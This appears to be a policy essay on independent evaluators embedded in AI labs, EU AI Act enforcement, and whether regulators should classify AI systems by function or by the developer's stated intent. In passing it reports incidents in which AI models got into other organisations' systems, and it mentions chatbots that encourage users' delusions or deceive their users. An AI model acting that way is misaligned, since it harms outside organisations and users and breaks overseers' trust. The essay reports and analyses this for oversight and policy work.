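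The restriction on interviews may matter more than the redactions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test and no document records this, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

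Neither Transluce at OpenAI nor METR at Anthropic takes payment from its host, though both accept free computing. Personal ties can also make an evaluator lenient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close personal ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The evaluators also depend on being invited back. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends.

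Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little they can use to check OpenAI's claims.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The first findings from these arrangements appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times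 as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Redactions with a narrow purpose can still prevent readers from checking most of an argument. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public evidence is weaker. One estimate, from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis.

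METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the result sound more certain than it was.

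In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who could only query the models probably couldn't have reached that view, since the threshold concerns the pace of research inside the company. The disagreement is also some evidence against Gyges, because METR publicly contradicted Anthropic while still working from the company's offices. It doesn't answer the point about authority, since METR can't make Anthropic reclassify anything.

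Outside evaluators don't always need to work on site. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In a pilot that also began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Companies may object less to sharing evidence about a model's behaviour than to sharing evidence about how they build the next one.

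### What the EU can demand

METR and the other evaluators work at a company's invitation, but the European Commission's AI Office doesn't need one. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, lists its main powers: demanding documents and information (Article 91), evaluating models (Article 92), ordering corrections (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

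Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording might allow evaluators to fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity, but nobody has tested it.

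Article 74 separately entitles national market surveillance authorities, which police high-risk systems, to a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. Source code would reveal little about what the hiring firm's chatbot can do. The high-risk rules for hiring aren't in force yet, and by March 2026 only eight member states had given the Commission a contact for market surveillance.

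So far the AI Office has asked companies for information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). There may have been two batches, or one of the dates is wrong.

The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says officials had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, probably in part because it regulates models on the EU market and OpenAI's agents were in an internal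 test. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to evaluate a model, or to have fined a model provider.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations has 36 staff, which may be too few to carry them out often.

### Should the law require evaluators inside laboratories?

Amodei wants legislation to replace the voluntary arrangements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed requiring frontier developers to accept evaluators inside their laboratories. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. His model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison supports a law over Anthropic's present arrangement because a bank can't choose its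 supervisors or make them leave.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies ask for rules they can afford and their rivals can't. Suppose hosting evaluators costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in California's SB 53 would remove most of this problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still have the advantage of having designed the system, since they are already settling what counts as adequate access and who is qualified to have it.

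In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different proposal, a permanent AI Safety Board in the US Commerce Department. Mills reports that companies could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted all year could cost up to about $91 million, which might worry a startup more than a company the size of Anthropic.

### What access costs

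The most serious drawback of outside access is the risk of theft, because every organisation that holds a copy of a powerful model is another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like on a model without being able to copy its weights, which they call de facto white-box access. OpenAI's secure on-site workspace follows the same general idea. It avoids most of the conflict between security and depth of access, but evaluators have to work on the developer's machines.

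Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the evidence about training that would persuade readers could also help a competitor. A company can instead show the full report to someone bound to secrecy. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management but is part of OpenAI. A regulator would be more independent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what METR couldn't publish.

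Skilled evaluators are scarce, and METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the checks on two leading developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the teams lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. More access can't make up for a lack of people who know what to look for, and it may worsen the shortage by giving the few skilled evaluators more to read.

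Outside checks also take time. METR published its view of Anthropic's models as of 15 July about sixteen weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6, so newer models could replace the ones Apollo starts with before its four-month assessment ends. Developers also want some delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that have a feasible technical fix, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, withholding that finding for a month protects the developer's reputation more than the users, who could stop relying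 on the chatbot if they knew.

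## When should function override stated intent?

There are too few skilled evaluators to test every AI system, so regulators have to accept most developers' descriptions unchecked. They still have to decide when evidence of what a system does should outweigh what its developer says it is for.

### The argument for function

The argument for classifying by function has four premises: developers can easily change their descriptions of a system, they gain by doing so, harm follows from what the system does, and testers can find out what it does. If all four hold, a regulator who relies on descriptions will miss systems that tests would have caught.

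A lawyer can add "not for recruitment" to the writing assistant's terms in minutes. The main objection is that false statements have legal consequences. The FTC issued an order against Workado, and California can seek up to $1 million for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But those consequences follow only if someone discovers that the statement is false, usually by comparing it with the product. Liability also does little about descriptions that are narrow but true. "Not intended for recruitment" may honestly describe the vendor's plans even if many of its customers are recruiters.

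Developers clearly benefit from a less strict classification, but they also have honest reasons to describe a system narrowly. A general-purpose system can do nearly everything, so its developer has to choose which uses to support. If regulators ignored that choice and classified systems by capability, nearly every chatbot would be in the strictest class. This is a good reason not to classify by capability alone, but a weaker objection to classifying by function, because the same chatbot may rank job applicants at one firm and only write menus at a bakery.

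Harm also depends on context. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist and Databricks co-founder, argues that a certifier can't foresee every task, setting and tool, including tools that don't exist yet. Stoica accepts some testing before release as a baseline, but wants independent assessors to continuously monitor what systems do in the real world. This supports classifying systems by function rather than by description or capability. But the comparison with prison works less well for rare, severe harms. People need a licence before they practise medicine, and they may not keep nerve gas at home even if they have never used it.

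The objection that tests are incomplete is harder to answer, because a system that fails a test for a capability may still have it. A regulator should therefore be more willing to use a test result to move a system into a stricter class than into a lighter one.

### The argument for intent

A developer can know its intentions before it builds anything, so a rule based on intent gives it early notice of its duties. Rules based on test results or impact give later notice. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Newsom, a developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, but it learns test results only after development and the system's impact only after release. By then it is too late to require care in choosing the training data. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing the test's thresholds early. *What Makes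 an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on capability thresholds while they are designing a test, before they have the results. The developer would then know the standard in advance, but it still wouldn't know how its system would be classified.

Stated intent is predictable mainly for products with one obvious job, even though it should be more predictable than a test score, which can rise by more than 30 points with a different memory setting. appliedAI's specialists couldn't decide how to classify 40% of the systems they examined, and law firms disagree about when a customer's prompt changes a chatbot's purpose.

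The provider usually knows more than any outsider about how it designed and trained a system, which is a reason to demand its evidence. This is not a reason to accept its conclusion, because the provider also has the most to gain from a class with lighter requirements and may know little about its customers.

Reading a developer's brochure is much cheaper than testing a model, since a single benchmark run can cost more than $20,000. But if the brochure is wrong and nobody checks, the regulator saves money while rejected applicants or other people are harmed.

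Intent matters more for judging how much blame a provider deserves than for classifying its system. A vendor that tried to keep recruiters from using its chatbot has done less wrong than one that marketed to them, even if both chatbots rank applicants. A regulator can fine the first vendor less while putting both chatbots in the same class.

### Schuett's six criteria

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and American law and from good legislative practice. A definition should cover neither too much nor too little. It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply with the information people typically have, and flexible enough to survive technical change.

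Schuett concluded that no existing definition of "AI" met the most important of these requirements, and that lawmakers should define the sources of risk instead. He rated three ways of doing so:

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | Technical approach, such as reinforcement learning | Application, such as facial recognition | Capability, such as moving physical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
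| Not over-inclusive | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

A rule for machines that can move objects would cover both vending machines and industrial robots. Because every option misses something, Schuett recommends combining them. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that rely on supervised learning and are used by law enforcement.

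The ratings for practicability now look too generous. Schuett thought information about a system's application was easy to obtain, but New York City can't see how much weight employers give a score, and the result is null compliance. He also thought many capabilities were either present or absent. That is true of a robot arm, but whether a model can carry out a cyberattack depends on its tools and how many attempts it gets.

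Schuett didn't rate stated intent, but by his criteria it would be practicable and under-inclusive, since a provider can leave a use out of its documents. A functional test would miss fewer systems but take more work, and it might wrongly flag some. The choice between them depends partly on how serious each kind of error is.

### What a miss costs

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 systems belong in scope. When companies classify their own systems, they correctly identify 40 of the 100 and flag no others. A functional test catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

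| Method | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Functional test | 90 | 10 | 90 |

If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the errors cost 60M under self-classification and 10M + 90F under the test. Ignoring the cost of testing, the test is better when 50M is greater than 90F, or when a miss costs more than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm. If each test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, 1,000 tests add 100F, and the test is better only when a miss costs more than 3.8 times as much as a false alarm.

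The ratio also depends on how common in-scope systems are. If only 10 of the 1,000 belonged in scope and both methods were as accurate as before, self-classification would catch 4. The test would catch 9 and wrongly flag 99, so it would be better only if a miss cost at least 19.8 times as much as a false alarm, even with free tests. In general, the test has the lower error cost when

M / F > (1 − p) × f / (p × (t − s)),

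where p is the share of systems that belong in scope, f is the share of the others that the test wrongly flags, and t and s are the shares of in-scope systems that the test and self-classification catch.

How much harm a false alarm does depends largely on the duties that come with a class. If a flagged company only has to register its system, a false alarm means some extra paperwork. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for such duties because they have little downside, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a rule restricts how a company can deploy a model. A regulator can therefore override a developer's description on fairly weak evidence to require registration, but should have much stronger evidence before taking a product off the market.

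### Goodhart's law and thresholds

The example assumes that the test keeps catching 90% of the systems that belong in scope, but companies will learn what it measures and some will adapt. This problem is similar to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control.

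Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. A threshold for training compute is open to all of them:

- Regressional: compute and danger are only correlated, so the threshold covers some harmless models even if nobody tries to avoid it.
- Extremal: the correlation comes from models of ordinary size and may not hold for far larger ones.
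- Causal: using less compute doesn't make a model safer if its developer gets the same ability another way.
- Adversarial: developers deliberately stay below the number.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that could help a developer stay below a training compute threshold without giving up capability. A developer can fine-tune a model heavily after the main training run, use an existing model to teach a new one (distillation is the best-known method), enlarge a smaller trained model, or let the finished model do more computation for each answer. They estimate that reusing a model can cut training compute by up to about ten times. A model that would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, might then need only 5 × 10²⁴ in the new run. If regulators count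 only that run, the model is at half the threshold.

More computation per answer can have an even larger effect. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about 99% of the training compute. That would be far too expensive for a free chatbot, but someone who needs one good answer could afford it.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is relatively hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it gets a less capable model if the architecture and training method stay the same. They expect better methods to weaken the link between compute and capability only gradually. Their argument became weaker in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding. New York lawmakers have since made it easier to use distillation to avoid regulation. According to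 Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the state's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

Pressure on a measure can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. Shrinking a training run without reducing the danger resembles the weak form. A law that applied only to developers that had found dangerous capabilities in their models could lead to something closer to the strong form. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers would then have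 a reason not to look. The public could end up knowing less about the danger than before the law, so a regulator that classifies by function has to require testing or arrange it independently.

Goodhart's law applies to stated intent too, and probably with more force, since rewriting a brochure is cheaper than distilling a model.

### Capabilities, uses or companies?

Maldonado argues for defining frontier models by capability. She sees no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ compute threshold that several American laws use. Only one model had passed it by February 2025, but the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have done so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. She wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the relevant dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a simpler definition,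 covering general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Either approach would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but both rely on test scores, which developers can keep low.

The venture capital firm a16z, which has a commercial interest in lighter rules for the startups it funds, prefers rules on how AI is used. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes someone who attacks a person with one but doesn't dictate how to make hammers. On this view, rules about the mathematics behind a model burden small developers without making criminals any more liable. The comparison works better for fraud, where there is a culprit to punish, than for a model that deceives its own user, who may have no way of noticing.

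Ball and Ramakrishnan make that objection, and they also doubt that rules about use are less burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Because the bill also covered minor decisions leading up to these, they think a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

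One proposal is to regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems, such as those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties would apply to the whole company, so it couldn't escape them by renaming a model or disputing whether an update counted as a new one. The rules could also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection against theft or sabotage by an employee. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht likewise wants policy to focus on the companies and inputs behind AI. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a version of this idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

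A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They admit they have no good answer for dangerous capabilities that spread to smaller developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against general measures of company size partly for this reason, and gives DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with great influence. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also depends on purpose. It counts research only if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so a company could relabel some of its spending as work on narrow tools.

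These proposals address different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. A rule for companies that spend $1 billion wouldn't protect the 400 job applicants, and a rule about hiring wouldn't stop anyone from stealing a model's weights. Maldonado herself would leave discrimination to laws about how people use AI.

### Four ways to combine function and intent

Regulators can use the developer's description for some decisions and evidence of function for others. The table compares four designs against the forms of relabelling described at the start, assuming that the presumption and the proxy both use a measurement, such as training compute.

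| Form of relabelling | Presumption the developer may rebut | All materials must agree | Cheap proxy triggers a test | Reclassification after observed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a capability | Resists | Resists only if another document uses the plain name | Resists | Resists |
| Narrowing the stated purpose | Resists | Resists only if other materials promote the use | Resists | Resists |
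| Calling a release a "preview" | Resists only if the rule covers previews | Resists only if other materials contradict it | Resists if testing comes before release | Resists |
| Redesigning to just under a threshold | Doesn't resist | Doesn't resist | Doesn't resist | Resists, but late |
| Reporting a weak test | Doesn't resist if the developer runs the test | Doesn't resist | Resists only if outsiders run or repeat the test | Resists, but late |

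A rebuttable presumption makes the developer, which has most of the evidence, prove that its system belongs in a class with lighter rules. The EU does this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But a developer rebuts the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the best ones, so it benefits from testing the model badly. A regulator could reject the rebuttal unless outsiders had been free to fine-tune the model and try for a higher score.

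Requiring all of a vendor's materials to agree, as the EU's draft guidelines do, is the design that takes the least work. But a vendor can still pass by making the same false claim in all of them.

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute, an easily measured proxy, to decide which models to test. Compute would trigger notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could require some precautions immediately, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly excludes compute from high-stakes decisions.

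Suppose a proxy selects 300 of the 1,000 invented systems for testing, including 90 of the 100 that belong in scope, and the test is as accurate as before. The test would catch 81 of those 90 and wrongly flag 21 other systems. Compared with testing everything, that means nine more misses, 69 fewer false alarms and 700 fewer tests. Even if tests were free, using the proxy would be better unless a miss did more than about 7.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. But if developers redesigned 30 of the 90 in-scope systems to stay below the proxy's limit, the test would catch only 54.

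A regulator could make it harder for developers to stay just under the limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines thresholds that depend on the largest model anyone has trained, such as a tenth of its compute. Such a threshold moves whenever a rival trains a larger model, so a developer can't easily stop just short of it, but also can't be sure of its own class when it starts training. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) raises the possibility of combining compute with evaluation results. To avoid the rule, a developer would have to stay under both limits if exceeding either one triggers it, but under only one if the rule requires exceeding both.

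Reclassifying a system after observing its use resists the most forms of relabelling, because it depends on what people have already done with the system. It is also the slowest approach, and it needs evidence that developers may not have, especially if anyone can download the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that companies that host models could report how many people download or query them. It also proposes requiring developers, and allowing users, to report harmful incidents, though it warns that even compulsory reporting systems in medicine suffer from under-reporting.

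Officials would then have to decide which other products a finding covers. A vendor might sell the same applicant-scoring system to resellers that each give it a different name. Ferrario points out that the AI Act has no test for whether two such systems are the same, so a fault an authority finds under one name isn't automatically corrected under the others. He would decide this with the criteria he applies to updated systems. For resold software, a regulator could first check whether the products run the same model with the same instructions.

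Late reclassification can be unfair to a provider that didn't foresee a use. A regulator can largely avoid this by applying the stricter duties only after it notifies the provider, allowing time to comply, and by fining only providers that knew about the use and said nothing. The vendor of the writing assistant would then have to deal with the recruiters among its customers once the regulator found them, but it would pay a penalty only if its records showed it had known.
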